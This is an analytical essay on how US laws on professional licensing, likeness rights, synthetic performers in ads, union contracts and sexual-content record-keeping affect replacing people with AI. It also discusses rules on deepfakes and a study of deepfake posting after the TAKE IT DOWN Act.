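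The Healthy Technology Act, a bill introduced in Congress in January 2025, would let AI prescribe drugs if the FDA had authorized it and the state allowed it. Workman (2026), in *Automating Licensed Professions*, notes that the bill doesn't settle who is liable when the AI gets a prescription wrong.

Some states have started by protecting professional titles. A 2025 Oregon law bars any "nonhuman entity", including an AI agent, from using nursing titles such as registered nurse. California's AB 489, which Newsom signed in October 2025, bans wording in an AI system that implies a licensed person is giving the advice, according to the California Hospital Association's *AB 489 (Bonta, D-Oakland)*. Assemblymember Mia Bonta (2025), who wrote the bill, said it would let the health professions' boards enforce title protections when AI systems misrepresent themselves.

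California went further in September 2026 with AB 1979, also by Bonta. While the bill was pending, the Medical Board of California (2026) said it would bar health care providers from using AI to "independently perform any clinical function" that the law reserves for a licensed person, or to direct unlicensed staff in such work. The second ban keeps providers from getting around the first by having an assistant follow a program's instructions without a nurse. Providers must also take reasonable steps to let their professionals exercise independent judgment when software advises them. Paubox (2026) reported that licensing boards would enforce the act from January 1, 2027.

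These duties fall on hospitals, clinics and group practices. For a company that sells a health chatbot directly to patients, the main new duty is confidentiality, because the act puts such chatbots under the state's medical privacy law. This closes part of the gap shown in the therapy table for Californians. But a clinic still can't let software do a nurse's assessment alone, while a patient can describe the same symptoms to an app at home. To act against the app, the boards would have to show that it was practicing medicine.

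### Law, and who may own a practice

In 1999, the Texas legislature exempted software from its definition of practicing law, provided the software clearly states that it is "not a substitute for the advice of an attorney". Months earlier, a federal court had banned the sale of Quicken Family Lawyer, a program that filled in wills and contracts, as the unauthorized practice of law. An appeals court lifted the ban after the amendment. The exemption doesn't cover a Texan without a law license who drafts a will for a friend, even if the will includes the same disclaimer.

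Lawsuits against newer services have mostly not settled whether those services practice law without a license. In 2023, an Illinois law firm sued DoNotPay, which advertised itself as a "robot lawyer", for practicing law without a license, but a federal judge dismissed the case because the firm hadn't shown that it was harmed. The Federal Trade Commission instead challenged DoNotPay's advertising, and the company agreed to pay $193,000 over claims that its service could match a human lawyer, which it had never tested. In March 2026, the American arm of the insurer Nippon Life sued OpenAI, alleging among other things that ChatGPT practiced law without a license when it helped a woman try to reopen a disability claim that she had settled.

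Allensworth notes that if an unlicensed person writes contracts for others, the bar association can send a letter telling them to stop. The case is more awkward when ChatGPT drafts a funeral-services contract, because the author might be the user who typed the request or the company that built the model. She also thinks it would be hard to work out what happened inside the company.

A California law signed in September 2026 prohibits lawyers from handing core legal work, such as drafting briefs, entirely to AI, according to the Governor of California's *California’s nation-leading AI framework just got stronger* (2026). Their clients can still have a chatbot draft a brief that they file themselves.

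Licensing also holds AI back. Where a practice rule applies, a licensed person must take responsibility for the software's work, and that person's time costs money. Ownership rules are another obstacle. Almost every state bars nonlawyers from owning a share of a law firm, though Arizona dropped its ban in 2021. Many states also bar ordinary companies from owning medical practices, but investors get around this by setting up a management company that collects fees from the practice.

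In most states, an investor can't own a firm in which lawyers check an AI's drafts, but can own a company that sells the drafts straight to the public as information, with no lawyer involved. The ownership ban is meant to keep investors from pressing lawyers to put profit ahead of clients, which is a reasonable concern, but here it steers money toward the service that protects clients less.

### Posts reserved for people

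A few laws now require specific jobs to be held by a human being. California's AB 2148, signed in June 2026, is a couple of sentences long and defines every public school employee, including teachers, nurses and principals, as a natural person. Local News Matters (2026) reported that the bill originally included sweeping limits on classroom technology, which legislators removed because of concerns about how they would work.

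GovBuddy's *AB 2148* (2026) reproduces the text, which also defines "a contractor performing services in a public school" as a natural person. Under a literal reading, no bus company could be a contractor. A court would probably read the clause as covering only individuals. In that case, a school that buys a tutoring program from a company is buying a product.

Senator Sabrina Cervantes' SB 928 does the same for California State University, where every faculty employee and every instructor of record (the person officially in charge of a course) must now be a qualified human. *Cervantes’ Bill to Prevent California State University Faculty from Being Replaced* mentions two earlier laws with similar rules for community colleges. Staff can still use AI tools under the new act, and the university had already signed a $17 million contract for ChatGPT.

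Both acts reserve the post for a person but don't set how much of the work that person must do. Neither limits how many students one teacher may have, so a university could give one professor 300 students and let software do most of the grading and answer most of the questions. Class-size rules and union contracts would limit that better than the new definitions do. An earlier report by Local News Matters (2026) found few examples of the university trying to replace faculty with AI, so the threat is mostly in the future. The faculty union wanted to act first, and reserving a post is easy while nobody is trying to automate it.

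The same week that Newsom signed AB 1979, he signed a law that subsidizes jobs for people instead of reserving jobs for them. *California just passed the strongest AI labor laws in the US* (Merchant, 2026) describes the law's tax credit for local newsrooms, which is $20,000 for each of the first five full-time reporters and $15,000 for each one after that. A newsroom with eight reporters would receive $145,000, and would lose $15,000 of it by replacing one of them with software. The publisher could still come out ahead if the replacement saved more than $15,000.

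### Whom licensing protects

Allensworth, who wrote *The Licensing Racket*, sees two reasons for resisting AI in the professions. Clients may get bad advice, and cheap contracts from a chatbot cut into lawyers' income. In Tennessee, she watched the board for alarm installers go after a programmer who sold face-recognition software to schools and hospitals, which the board considered close enough to installing alarms. Getting a license would have taken months, and by then competitors had caught up with him.

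Backers of the recent laws have been open about also wanting to protect jobs. Illinois described its act as also "protecting the jobs of Illinois’ thousands of qualified behavioral health providers" (quoted in Data Privacy and Security Insider, 2025). The California Nurses Association sponsored AB 1979, and its president, Sandy Reding, told National Nurses United that employers want AI to replace as many nurses as possible at the expense of patients' safety. The safety argument can be right even if the people making it want to keep their jobs. Nurses do catch mistakes, and they are well placed to notice those made by a hospital's software.

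The access argument is strongest for people who would otherwise get no help. Many people can't afford $650 a month for therapy or a lawyer's fee for a simple contract, and Allensworth thinks AI could widen their access if someone finds a responsible way to offer it. The 2015 White House review found that most research showed no gain in quality or safety from licensing, with the caveat that quality is hard to measure. That research mostly compared stricter and looser rules for human workers, so it doesn't show what would happen if anyone could offer a chatbot as a therapist.

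In a Dartmouth trial published in 2025, 210 adults with depression, anxiety or a risk of an eating disorder either used Therabot, a chatbot built for therapy, for four weeks or were put on a waiting list. Symptoms among the depressed users fell by 51% on average, much more than in the waiting group. However, the researchers monitored the conversations and stepped in when necessary, and a waiting list is a weak comparison. Illinois would forbid a company to sell Therabot to the public as therapy unless a licensed person conducted the therapy, but a general chatbot that nobody has tested for this purpose can stay on the market if its maker doesn't call it therapy.

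Allensworth expects that much of what now counts as practicing law will stop requiring a license or a live person, and she welcomes the change. She doubts that licensing boards will make it on their own, because most of their members belong to the profession and know little about the effects of regulation. California nonetheless leaves enforcement of AB 1979 to its licensing boards, so boards made up largely of clinicians will help decide which clinical functions software may perform alone.

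## Consent and likeness rights of actors, models and singers

An advertiser needs an actor's permission to show the actor's face or a digital replica of the actor. A synthetic performer resembles no real person, so the advertiser doesn't need anyone's permission and often doesn't have to pay anyone.

The two are harder to tell apart than their definitions suggest. Image generators learn what faces look like from pictures of real people, and they sometimes produce a recognizable likeness of one of them. The online shop Shein displayed an AI-made model who closely resembled Luigi Mangione, a well-known criminal defendant, and then removed the images, according to the law firm ArentFox Schiff's *The Business of AI Avatars*. Even an accidental resemblance can lead to a lawsuit, so advertisers have to guess before publishing an image whether viewers will recognize a real person in it.

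### The right of publicity

Most US states recognize a *right of publicity*, which lets people control the commercial use of their name, face or voice. In California, a company that knowingly uses someone's likeness to sell something without prior consent can owe damages, lost profits and that person's legal fees, according to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee.

Courts have sometimes read likeness rights broadly. In 1988, a federal appeals court let the singer Bette Midler sue Ford over a commercial. She had turned the job down, and Ford's ad agency had hired one of her former backing singers to imitate her. Four years later the same court let Vanna White, who turns the letters on *Wheel of Fortune*, sue Samsung over an ad that showed a robot in a blonde wig and a gown beside a letter board. The robot didn't have White's face, but viewers could tell it stood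 for her. An invented face can lead to the same kind of lawsuit if it makes the public think of one particular person.

The right also varies by state, generally applies only to commercial uses, and doesn't cover many of the harms that replicas can do, such as fraud by impersonation (Protzmann 2026, *Digital Replicas, Synthetic Performers, and Advertising Law*). Copyright offers little help, since it generally doesn't protect a voice or the shape of a face.

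### Stronger rules for replicas

Several states have strengthened likeness rights since 2024. Tennessee's ELVIS Act protects a person's voice as well as their image. It also makes a company liable for distributing technology whose main purpose is to produce a particular person's voice or likeness without consent.

California's AB 2602 applies to contract clauses that let a replica do work the performer would otherwise have done in person. Such a clause is unenforceable if it doesn't describe the intended uses in reasonable detail and the performer had no lawyer or union to help negotiate it. A vague clause can therefore still bind a performer who had a lawyer. A companion law, AB 1836, requires the consent of a dead performer's heirs before anyone puts a replica of that performer in a film or recording. In 2026 California also passed SB 1111, which adds replicas to the state's general right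 of publicity. According to Frankfurt Kurnit's *California Legislation* (2026), AB 2602 governs contracts that grant replica rights, while SB 1111 governs unauthorized replicas.

New York's Fashion Workers Act covers models, who rarely have a union. Since June 2025, an agency or client has needed a model's separate written consent to create or use a replica. An agency can't avoid this requirement by making the model grant a power of attorney.

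Replica law can also apply when a company sells a clone of a real person's voice under an invented name. In *Lehrman v. Lovo*, two voice actors say they sold recordings through the freelance site Fiverr on the assurance that the recordings were for internal or academic use. They allege that Lovo, a speech-software company, trained its model on the recordings and sold clones of their voices under pseudonyms. A federal court in New York let them pursue their main claims, including breach of contract and violation of New York's right of publicity.

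### Why an invented face becomes attractive

These laws raise the cost of using a real person's likeness but not the cost of using an invented face, so stronger protections against replication make invented faces a more attractive option.

The law creates a larger cost gap between people and AI substitutes here than payroll taxes do, since those add only a modest percentage to a wage. Without a right of publicity, an advertiser could copy a model's face for free, so the whole license fee exists because of the law. Abolishing the right would close the gap, but models would no longer be paid when advertisers copied their faces.

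The incentive to use an invented face instead of a real performer is strongest where nobody knows the performer. A perfume company that hires a film star is paying for her fame, which an invented face doesn't have. A catalog retailer only needs someone of the right size to model a raincoat. So laws on replicas probably help stars most, though they were already hard to replace, and may make other performers slightly easier to replace.

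There is little evidence of how often brands use AI models to avoid needing a real person's consent. Jenkins (2025), in *A holiday tale of AI replicas and ghosts of performers past*, lists Levi's, Mango, Guess and H&M among the brands using AI models, and argues that synthetic workers "de-risk labour" operationally, financially and legally. But a brand could choose them purely because they are cheap. H&M got consent for the digital twins of 30 real models it announced in 2025, and the models keep the rights to their twins.

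### New York's and California's labels

New York responded with a labeling law, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025 and which took effect on June 9, 2026. The New York State Assembly's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2025) defines a synthetic performer as a digital asset, made or modified with generative AI or a software algorithm, that is meant to look like a human performer but is "not recognizable as any identifiable natural performer." Anyone who sells goods or services and makes an advertisement with such a figure must conspicuously disclose it if they actually know the figure is there. The penalty is $1,000 for a first violation and $5,000 for each later one.

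The law exempts audio advertisements and ads in which AI only translates a human performer's words. Ads for films, television shows and video games need no label if the synthetic performer appears in the work in the same way. Television stations, newspapers and other media that run the ad are not liable. The law gives viewers and actors no express right to sue, so the state attorney general will probably enforce it, according to the law firm McDermott's *New York's synthetic performer disclosure law*.

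The knowledge requirement inadvertently lets an advertiser avoid labeling a stock photograph by not asking where the model came from.

California followed with SB 1050, which became law on September 16, 2026, according to CalMatters' *SB 1050* (2026). It requires a label only when a synthetic performer features "prominently" in an ad, but it covers voices, which New York leaves out. Greenspoon Marder's *New York Started It, California Looks to Be Next* gives "no human performer is depicted" as an example of an acceptable label. California enforces the rule through its existing false-advertising and unfair-competition laws. A station or website must stop running an unlabeled ad once someone serves it with a court order against the ad.

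Both laws are meant mainly to protect viewers. The law firm MSK notes that the sponsors of the New York bill argued that unlabeled synthetic performers make it harder to tell fact from fiction. The actors' union SAG-AFTRA was the law's biggest supporter, according to *Ads in New York must now label AI-generated 'synthetic performers'* (Huamani, 2026). But the law gives actors neither a veto nor any money, so they benefit only if the label discourages advertisers from using synthetic performers.

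Advertisers fought both bills. The American Association of Advertising Agencies said that New York's would inject "compliance uncertainty" and undermine innovation. MediaPost's *Gov. Newsom Signs Law Requiring Disclosure Of AI-Generated Performers In Ads* (2026) reports the industry's claim that California's places "severe burdens on ordinary commercial speech", which raises the constitutional question of how far a state can compel disclosure. A few words on a screen are hardly a severe burden, but the complaint about uncertainty is stronger. New York's definition of a synthetic performer includes figures that a "software algorithm" has modified, and it's unclear how much retouching would make an unknown human model count as one. The New York State Broadcasters Association also thought the definition too broad.

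The label may matter most if viewers dislike learning that a performer is AI-generated. Toys "R" Us drew a backlash in 2024 for an AI-made commercial about its founder's childhood, and Levi's drew one for planning to show more diverse models by generating them with AI instead of hiring them. Manatt's *New York Synthetic Performer Law* predicts that some advertisers will avoid the label by making AI twins of real models or actors, which the New York law doesn't cover. The disclosure law would then partly undo the incentive that consent laws created to use fully synthetic performers, and push advertisers back toward real people, who can refuse or charge a fee.

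That would help models who license their digital twins, but it would do less for photographers and makeup artists, because using a digital twin doesn't require a photo shoot.

### Tilly Norwood and the actors' union

In September 2025, the Dutch actor and producer Eline Van der Velden said at an industry event in Zurich that talent agents were interested in Tilly Norwood, an AI actress created by her company. The actors' union SAG-AFTRA replied that Tilly was not an actor but a computer-generated character, built on the work of performers who had neither agreed nor been paid. Van der Velden called the character a creative work and not a replacement for people. A Scottish actress, Briony Monroe, said she recognized her own face in Tilly, which the company denied. If Monroe is right, there was a real person whose consent the company could have sought.

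The union's film and television contract at the time was the 2023 agreement that ended a strike of nearly four months. It required little of a studio using a synthetic performer beyond notifying the union first and bargaining over any appropriate payment, and it set no amount for that payment.

Before the 2026 negotiations, many people expected SAG-AFTRA to demand a "Tilly Tax", which would require a studio using a synthetic performer to pay into a fund what a human actor would have earned. Two studio sources called this a nonstarter because the studios' use of synthetic performers was still hypothetical, according to TheWrap's *SAG-AFTRA's New AI Protections*.

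According to the Association of Talent Agents' *ATA Excerpted Summary 2026 TV/Theatrical Tentative Agreement* (2026), the studios agree as a compromise that they don't intend to put a synthetic performer in a human role unless it brings "significant additional value" to the production, even compared with a digital replica of a real actor. To use one, a studio has to notify the union and bargain on a fixed schedule. If it breaks these terms, the union can seek damages in arbitration, and an arbitrator may award more than an actor would have earned.

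The comparison with a replica gives the union an answer if a producer argues that a stunt is too dangerous for any actor. The union can say that a replica of an actor could do it just as safely, and the actor would have to agree and be paid. Duncan Crabtree-Ireland, the union's chief negotiator, says replicas and synthetic performers can do nearly the same things. If so, a producer will seldom have a good reason to use a synthetic performer that resembles nobody instead of a replica.

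Critics within the union think the test is too vague to hold up, according to RedShark News. The contract doesn't define "significant additional value". Crabtree-Ireland answers that the uncertainty deters studios, since they can't know what an arbitrator will decide. He expects bargaining and arbitration to take about a month. That delay is expensive for a production that has already booked a soundstage, but it may not be for a film made mostly on computers.

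The 2026 agreement and the union's separate contract for commercials both define a figure as synthetic only if no human voices it. A studio that hires someone to voice an AI-made face therefore seems to be outside these rules, though it would have to pay the voice actor.

The same contract makes replicas more expensive. A studio that uses a replica made by someone else, such as the actor, must now pay at least the union's daily minimum, plus residuals (payments for reuse) where a live actor would get them. For films that start shooting from July 2027, studios will also need consent before using a replica to dub an actor into another language. Without the rule on synthetic performers, these terms would have given studios more reason to use an invented actor instead.

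Members ratified the contract on June 4, 2026, with 91.42% in favor, according to SAG-AFTRA's *More AI Protections. Enhanced Scale Compensation. A Path to One Pension* (2026). Only about 19% of eligible members voted, according to Dalton's *Actors' union approves 4-year contract with studios and streamers* (2026). The contract runs until June 2030, so members will be relying on an undefined phrase for four years while AI video keeps improving.

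### One advertisement made three ways

The union did get something like a Tilly Tax for commercials in a 2025 contract, which SAG-AFTRA (2025) has published. Johnston, Rothaus and colleagues (2025) note in *New SAG-AFTRA Commercials Contract Is Now in Effect* that the union reached the deal without a strike.

Suppose a coffee chain that has signed this contract makes a 30-second ad with two speaking parts, a customer and a barista. A human actor plays the customer, and the chain is deciding how to cast the barista. The ad will run for a year on streaming platforms, including in New York and California.

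The contract sets a minimum of $10,000 per actor for a year on streaming platforms. The *session fee*, the payment for a day's work, is assumed to be $800. Employers also pay 23.5% on top for health and pension plans (a little less for some companies). The totals exclude holding fees, which keep an ad available for use, and any credit of one fee against another.

| | Human actor | Digital replica of an actor | Synthetic performer |
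|---|---|---|---|
| Consent | Ordinary contract, for up to 24 months' use | Signed consent to a reasonably specific description of the new performance | None, unless the prompt uses a real performer's name or picture |
| Minimum payment | $13,338 | $13,832 | $3,832 or $11,482 |
| Who receives it | The actor and the benefit plans | The actor and the benefit plans | The benefit plans |
| New York and California synthetic-performer label | No | No | Yes |
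| Can the barista recommend the coffee from experience? | Yes, if true | Only if the real actor has had that experience | No |

The replica costs $494 more than the live actor because the contract sets the payment for it at one and a half session fees. The chain would still save money if it avoided a $5,000 day of filming and could generate the performance cheaply, since the extra fee would offset only about a tenth of that saving.

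Advertisers need some care to stay within the limits of an actor's consent to a replica. In the contract's example, an actor agrees that her replica may float through the air to show how light a yogurt is. The advertiser can later show the replica floating on a magic carpet, but needs new consent to show it meditating on a mountain. It can change the replica's shirt color without asking, but not its eye color. An actor's consent is suspended during a strike, and the advertiser generally has to delete the replica once its right to use the ad ends.

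The clause is ambiguous, so the synthetic barista could cost the chain either $3,832 or $11,482. On the first reading, the chain pays the benefit plans one and a half session fees ($1,200), plus 23.5% of the total of those fees and the $10,000 for use. On the second, it pays the plans the $1,200, 23.5% of that $1,200, and the full $10,000. The first reading seems more likely. The contract forbids using a synthetic performer "primarily or materially" to save money, and a company that does so owes the plans what the actor would have earned, here $10,800. On the second reading, breaking this rule would cost less than following it, which would be odd.

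In either case the money supports the union's health and pension plans rather than going directly to any actor. The person who would have played the barista may not earn enough that year to qualify for those plans.

If the chain also replaces the actor playing the customer, the commercial has only synthetic performers. For such commercials, the contract sets no amount and requires the two sides to negotiate a contribution, "if any". The chain could therefore pay nothing to replace both actors, though replacing only one costs at least $3,832.

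A company that hasn't signed the contract owes none of these payments. It can pay a human barista whatever the two agree on, or generate one with AI and add a label. If it leaves out the label, New York's fine for a first violation is $1,000, less than the $1,300 union minimum for showing one actor on streaming platforms for four weeks. New York's act doesn't say whether each broadcast is a separate violation, which could make the total fine much larger.

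The law clearly favors the human only in the last row of the table. The Federal Trade Commission requires endorsements to reflect the endorser's honest opinion or experience. A synthetic barista has never tasted coffee, so an ad can't have it claim to drink a particular brand every morning. Protzmann, who works for the advertising industry's self-regulatory body, says that an "AI-generated" label can't make a false claim of human experience true. For an ad that depends on a satisfied customer, this rule may be a bigger obstacle than any fee.

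### Songs without a singer

A famous singer can invoke the right of publicity, or the ELVIS Act in Tennessee, against an AI song that imitates them, but a song with an AI voice that imitates nobody needs no singer's consent.

Xania Monet, an AI-powered singer, reportedly drew 17 million streams in two months, which led to a $3 million record deal. The poet Telisha Jones created the character, writes the lyrics, and uses AI software to turn them into songs. The deal therefore paid Jones, but not a session singer or a band.

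Most AI songs find almost no listeners. In November 2025 the streaming service Deezer said it was receiving 50,000 fully AI-generated tracks a day, about a third of all new uploads. They made up around 0.5% of its streams, and Deezer judged up to 70% of those streams to be fraudulent, meaning bots or other tricks produced them to collect royalties. Streaming services usually divide a royalty pool according to each track's share of listening. At 0.5%, AI tracks would take about $5 of every $1,000 if the service paid for all their streams, and as little as $1.50 if it caught and excluded the fraudulent ones. Human musicians lose little at that level, but the share will probably grow as the songs get better.

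### Work that nobody owns

US copyright law instead favors people over AI substitutes, because it requires a human author. In March 2025 a federal appeals court upheld the Copyright Office's refusal to register a picture that Stephen Thaler said his machine had made on its own. If a company publishes such a picture, anyone can copy it, whereas copyright can protect an actor's filmed performance.

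The Copyright Office protects the parts of an AI-assisted work that a person wrote, selected or arranged, though it has said that prompts alone generally don't make the user an author. Xania Monet's lyrics are protected because Jones wrote them, but the character's face and persona may not be. ArentFox Schiff adds that two companies using the same image generator may end up with nearly identical characters.

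How much this deters a company depends on what it sells. The coffee chain doesn't care much if someone copies its barista after the campaign ends, and trademark law still protects its name and logo. A record label sells the recording itself, so it would lose a lot if rivals could distribute the same track. A studio planning ten films around one synthetic star would have reason to worry that competitors could use her too.

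Copyright's human-author rule protects actors less than it first appears to. It gives a company a reason to keep some people involved in a film, but it matters little whether any of them act. A film with an entirely synthetic cast can still have a human screenwriter, director and editor, and copyright would cover their contributions. A studio that replaced its actors and kept its writers could still stop people from copying most of what made the film valuable.

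### The free-speech case against wider likeness rights

If the gap exists because an invented face belongs to nobody, one answer would be to widen the right of publicity to cover faces that merely remind people of someone. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, opposes such broad likeness rights. It accepts that people should be able to stop an ad that falsely claims their endorsement, but says the right of publicity has already grown to cover almost any speech that "evokes" someone's identity.

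EFF's main target was the No AI FRAUD Act, a bill in Congress that would have created a federal right over digital depictions of people. EFF argued that the bill defined these so broadly that it would have covered docudramas, parodies, political cartoons and pictures of one's own children. The bill also classed the new right as intellectual property, which would have removed websites' usual immunity for what users post. EFF expected websites to respond by deleting anything that might bring a lawsuit. It thinks existing laws on defamation, false endorsement and unfair competition can handle most of the real harm. Defamation and unfair-competition law are well tested, but they do more for someone misrepresented by a fake than for a model who has lost a job.

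EFF also argues that a stronger right can hurt performers. It quotes law professor Jennifer Rothman on an early draft of another bill, the NO FAKES Act, which would have let record companies hold the rights to their artists' replicas. A label could then have made cheap recordings with replicas, including those of dead stars, instead of paying living singers. The later version described by ArentFox Schiff lets people license their replica rights but not sell them, which partly answers the objection. A long exclusive license signed by a young singer with no bargaining power could still have much the same effect.

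EFF's arguments about satire and user posts apply less to paid advertising, where the right of publicity began, but a wider right would cause trouble there too. If any resemblance were enough for a lawsuit, advertisers would have to worry about every invented face, which might lead some to hire actors. But a company could also be sued for hiring an actor who happened to look like a celebrity.

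## Sexual-content and research rules that protect a real person

Likeness rights mostly protect a performer's control and income. Two other sets of US rules, on sexually explicit films and on research with volunteers, exist mainly to protect people from harm while they perform or take part. If an AI substitute replaces the person, the rules no longer apply, and usually the reason for them is gone too. The question is harder when the substitute still depicts or imitates someone.

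### Age records for adult performers

US producers of sexually explicit material must examine each performer's identity document, record the name, date of birth and any aliases, and state on every copy where they keep the records. A first violation can bring up to five years in prison. The duty dates from 1988 and is meant to ensure that no performer is a minor. According to the Department of Justice's *Revised Regulations for Records Relating to Visual Depictions of Sexually Explicit Conduct* (2008), producers who have to check ages are less likely to exploit a child through carelessness or deliberate indifference.

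Section 2257 of the federal criminal code determines whether a producer must keep records for an AI-made performer. The current text, in the U.S. Code's *Crimes and Criminal Procedure*, covers anyone who produces a "digitally- or computer-manipulated image of an actual human being", along with films, pictures and other matter. In 2003 Congress added "computer generated image" to the statute, which seemed to cover images with no performer in them. The Justice Department then proposed a rule that counted anyone who creates such an image as a producer. Two commenters objected that the Supreme Court had allowed restrictions only on depictions of actual people. The Department's final rule, *Inspection of Records Relating to Depiction of Sexually Explicit Performances* (2005), kept the record-keeping duty for people who digitally manipulate images of actual human beings and dropped it for those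 who generate images that depict no actual person, such as cartoons. In 2006 Congress added the phrase about an actual human being to the statute.

The 2003 wording was narrower than it looked because it excluded any activity that didn't involve hiring performers or arranging for them to take part. The 2006 amendment removed that exclusion for manipulated images, so someone who alters a picture of a woman he has never met now counts as a producer. Congress extended the duty where a real person appears and deleted the words that might have covered invented people. The duty doesn't apply to AI performers because of that choice, though Congress was thinking of cartoons rather than today's image generators.

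The text leaves a little doubt because its list also includes "digital image" and "picture" without the words about an actual human being, so a prosecutor could argue that a wholly AI-made picture counts. But the producer must record the details of every performer, meaning a person portrayed, and an invented figure has no date of birth to record. The current regulation, in the government's online eCFR, also refers to a depiction of "an actual human being" when it defines the original producer. Caveduck, an AI service, tells users that the record-keeping law doesn't apply to it because no real people take part. This blanket notice is right for an invented character but wrong for an altered picture of a real person.

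The danger of filming a minor disappears when nobody is filmed, much as driver fatigue disappears from a driverless truck. The legal duty to check and document performers' ages also lapses, but this saves little. The Free Speech Coalition's *Long-Running 2257 Legal Battle Over as FSC Declares Victory* (2021) recommends that producers do these checks whatever the statute requires, since filming a minor carries at least 15 years in prison. The Coalition is the adult industry's trade group and has an interest in playing down the need for the law, but a careful producer following its advice would do most of this work anyway.

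Section 2257 mainly added legal risk. FBI agents raided more than thirty businesses in 2005 and 2006 looking for faulty records, and even a misfiled record could be a felony. A federal appeals court has since barred inspections without a warrant and held the record rules unconstitutional as applied to most of the producers who sued. Other producers must still keep the records. An AI producer avoids that remaining risk, but saves far more by having no performers to pay.

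The lapse creates a problem for investigators. Someone who films a coerced adult or a child can claim that the footage is AI-made, and the statute doesn't require makers of AI imagery to keep anything that would support or disprove the claim. Requiring them to keep generation records would help, and would burden honest producers very little.

### Forged images of real people

Under the US *TAKE IT DOWN Act* (2025), a person who knowingly publishes an intimate "digital forgery" of an identifiable adult online without consent can go to prison for up to two years. The publisher must intend harm or cause it, and the forgery must be realistic enough that a reasonable viewer couldn't tell it from an authentic image. If the person shown is a minor, the maximum is three years, and the prosecutor must prove an intent to abuse, humiliate or harass the minor or to arouse someone. Since May 2026, platforms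 have had to take an image down within 48 hours of a valid request and make reasonable efforts to find identical copies.

These protections don't cover an invented figure. The act protects someone whose face, likeness or other distinguishing feature appears in the image, and only that person or a representative can sign a removal request. This seems right when the figure resembles nobody, but it works less well when a forger puts one woman's face on another woman's body. *Everything You Need to Know About the Take It Down Act*, a guide from the law firm C.A. Goldberg, treats it as unclear whether the second woman has any protection. Since the definition includes a unique birthmark or other recognizable feature, she is probably covered if people could identify her by a tattoo and probably not otherwise. That leaves out many adult performers whose filmed bodies could end up under someone else's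 face.

The law also treats a forged image a little more lightly than a real one. Threatening to publish an adult's real intimate image can bring two years in prison, compared with 18 months for a forgery. Victims can sue in federal court over the disclosure of a real image, but a bill to extend that right to AI-made images was still pending in June 2026, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *Pornographic internet websites* (2026).

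California goes further by requiring websites to act before anyone complains. Governor Newsom signed AB 1705 on September 30, 2026, and it takes effect on January 1, 2027. A site that accepts sexually explicit uploads must take reasonable steps to keep out material showing minors or people who didn't consent. Uploaders must certify, under penalty of perjury, that everyone shown was an adult and consented to both the depiction and the upload. For each violation, a victim can recover up to $75,000 without proving a loss of that size, and a public prosecutor can seek $25,000. Each full day online is a separate violation, so a clip that stays up for ten days could cost a site $250,000 in civil penalties alone.

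AB 1705 doesn't cover invented people either. Its text, in GovBuddy's *AB 1705* (2026), applies to imagery "created or substantially altered through digitization", and it uses an older California definition that limits digitization to realistically depicting a real person's nude body or showing the person in sexual conduct that never happened.

The drafting is also circular. The act defines "sexually explicit content" as content that shows a "depicted individual", and a depicted individual as someone who was a minor or did not consent. Read literally, it requires uploaders to have a certificate of consent only for material that shows minors or people who did not consent. A court will presumably read the definition as covering any real person, since the act would otherwise achieve nothing.

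Even so, AI producers will probably have to provide the certificate. A site that fails to collect one is presumed to have broken its duty of care, and its staff can't reliably tell an invented figure from a real person by looking, so the safe policy is to require a certificate for every upload. Someone uploading a wholly invented scene can sign it in a minute, because the scene has no real people whose age or consent could make the certificate false. If the scene has four performers, the uploader needs all four to agree to the upload and has to be able to prove it later.

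Lawyers for the adult industry expect the burden on real performances to grow. In XBIZ's *California Legislature Passes Stricter UGC Rules for Adult Sites* (2026), the attorney Corey Silverstein says that section 2257 is mainly about age, while AB 1705 adds consent and puts duties directly on the websites. He warns that videos already online are probably not exempt from the duty of care. Such checks can remove a lot of material. In December 2020, after reports that it hosted videos of abused minors, Pornhub deleted everything from unverified users, which was more than 10 million of its 13.5 million videos. Some of those must have been lawful recordings by people who had never gone through verification. An AI producer can replace a deleted library without finding performers, so a strict consent rule gives sites some reason to prefer invented figures.

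### What happened after the federal law passed

The House passed the TAKE IT DOWN Act on April 28, 2025. A week later MrDeepfakes, one of the largest sites for sexual deepfakes, shut down after losing a service provider. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2025), in *Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks*, tested whether the two events together reduced this material elsewhere. They counted weekly posts on 4chan and two unnamed sites from November 2024 to September 2025. They compared each deepfake section with a combination of the same site's other pornographic sections, weighted to match the deepfake section's trend before the House vote. They estimated the effect from the gap between the two after the vote.

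| Section | Extra posts per week | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| 4chan, adult requests | 3,294 | 0.100 |
| Site A, fakes and deepfakes | 737 | 0.037 |
| Site B, AI-generated | 103 | 0.020 |
| Site B, fakes | 17 | 0.535 |
| Site B, celebrities | −65 | 0.167 |

To get the p-values, they repeated the exercise on the other sections and calculated the share that diverged as sharply. Only ten sections on 4chan were usable, so the lowest possible p-value there was 0.100. Only the celebrity section fell below its comparison, and that drop could easily be chance.

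The act and the closure probably didn't suppress deepfakes on these sites in the first five months. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro's claim that the act caused some of the increases is harder to accept. Activity on Site A began to climb in mid-March, six weeks before the vote. 4chan was offline from April 14 to April 25, so its comparison starts while activity there was still recovering. Image generators were also improving throughout, and a comparison with other kinds of pornography can't remove the effect of that improvement. Site B's "AI-generated" label covers invented figures as well as real people, so part of its growth may not come from deepfakes.

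The study also couldn't test the 48-hour removal rule, which began eight months after its data ended. By September 2026 the FTC was asking people, in *How to report a platform that doesn't take down your intimate images* (2026), to report platforms that missed the deadline. If the rule works, it will probably work first on large platforms that want to stay on good terms with regulators, and least on the kind of site in the study.

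### Whether replacement spares anyone

In the 4chan data, 86.1% of a sample of 1,000 opening posts asked for fabricated images of someone. Most of the targets seemed to be private individuals, often a girlfriend, coworker or classmate. Synthetic performers won't protect these victims, however good they become, because the person making the request wants images of a particular woman.

Whether replacing paid performers with AI protects anyone depends on who would have performed. A consenting adult replaced by an invented figure loses income and is spared little, while a coerced performer might be spared a great deal. Suppose 98 of every 100 performers work by choice and AI takes half of the market. About 49 willing people lose their work, and at best one unwilling person escapes. Someone could reasonably think that one escape is worth the 49 jobs, but even one is optimistic. Record-keeping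 and consent rules push lawful producers toward AI because switching spares them the work of complying. A trafficker who already ignores the rules saves nothing by avoiding them, and would switch only if cheap AI material drove down the price of real performances.

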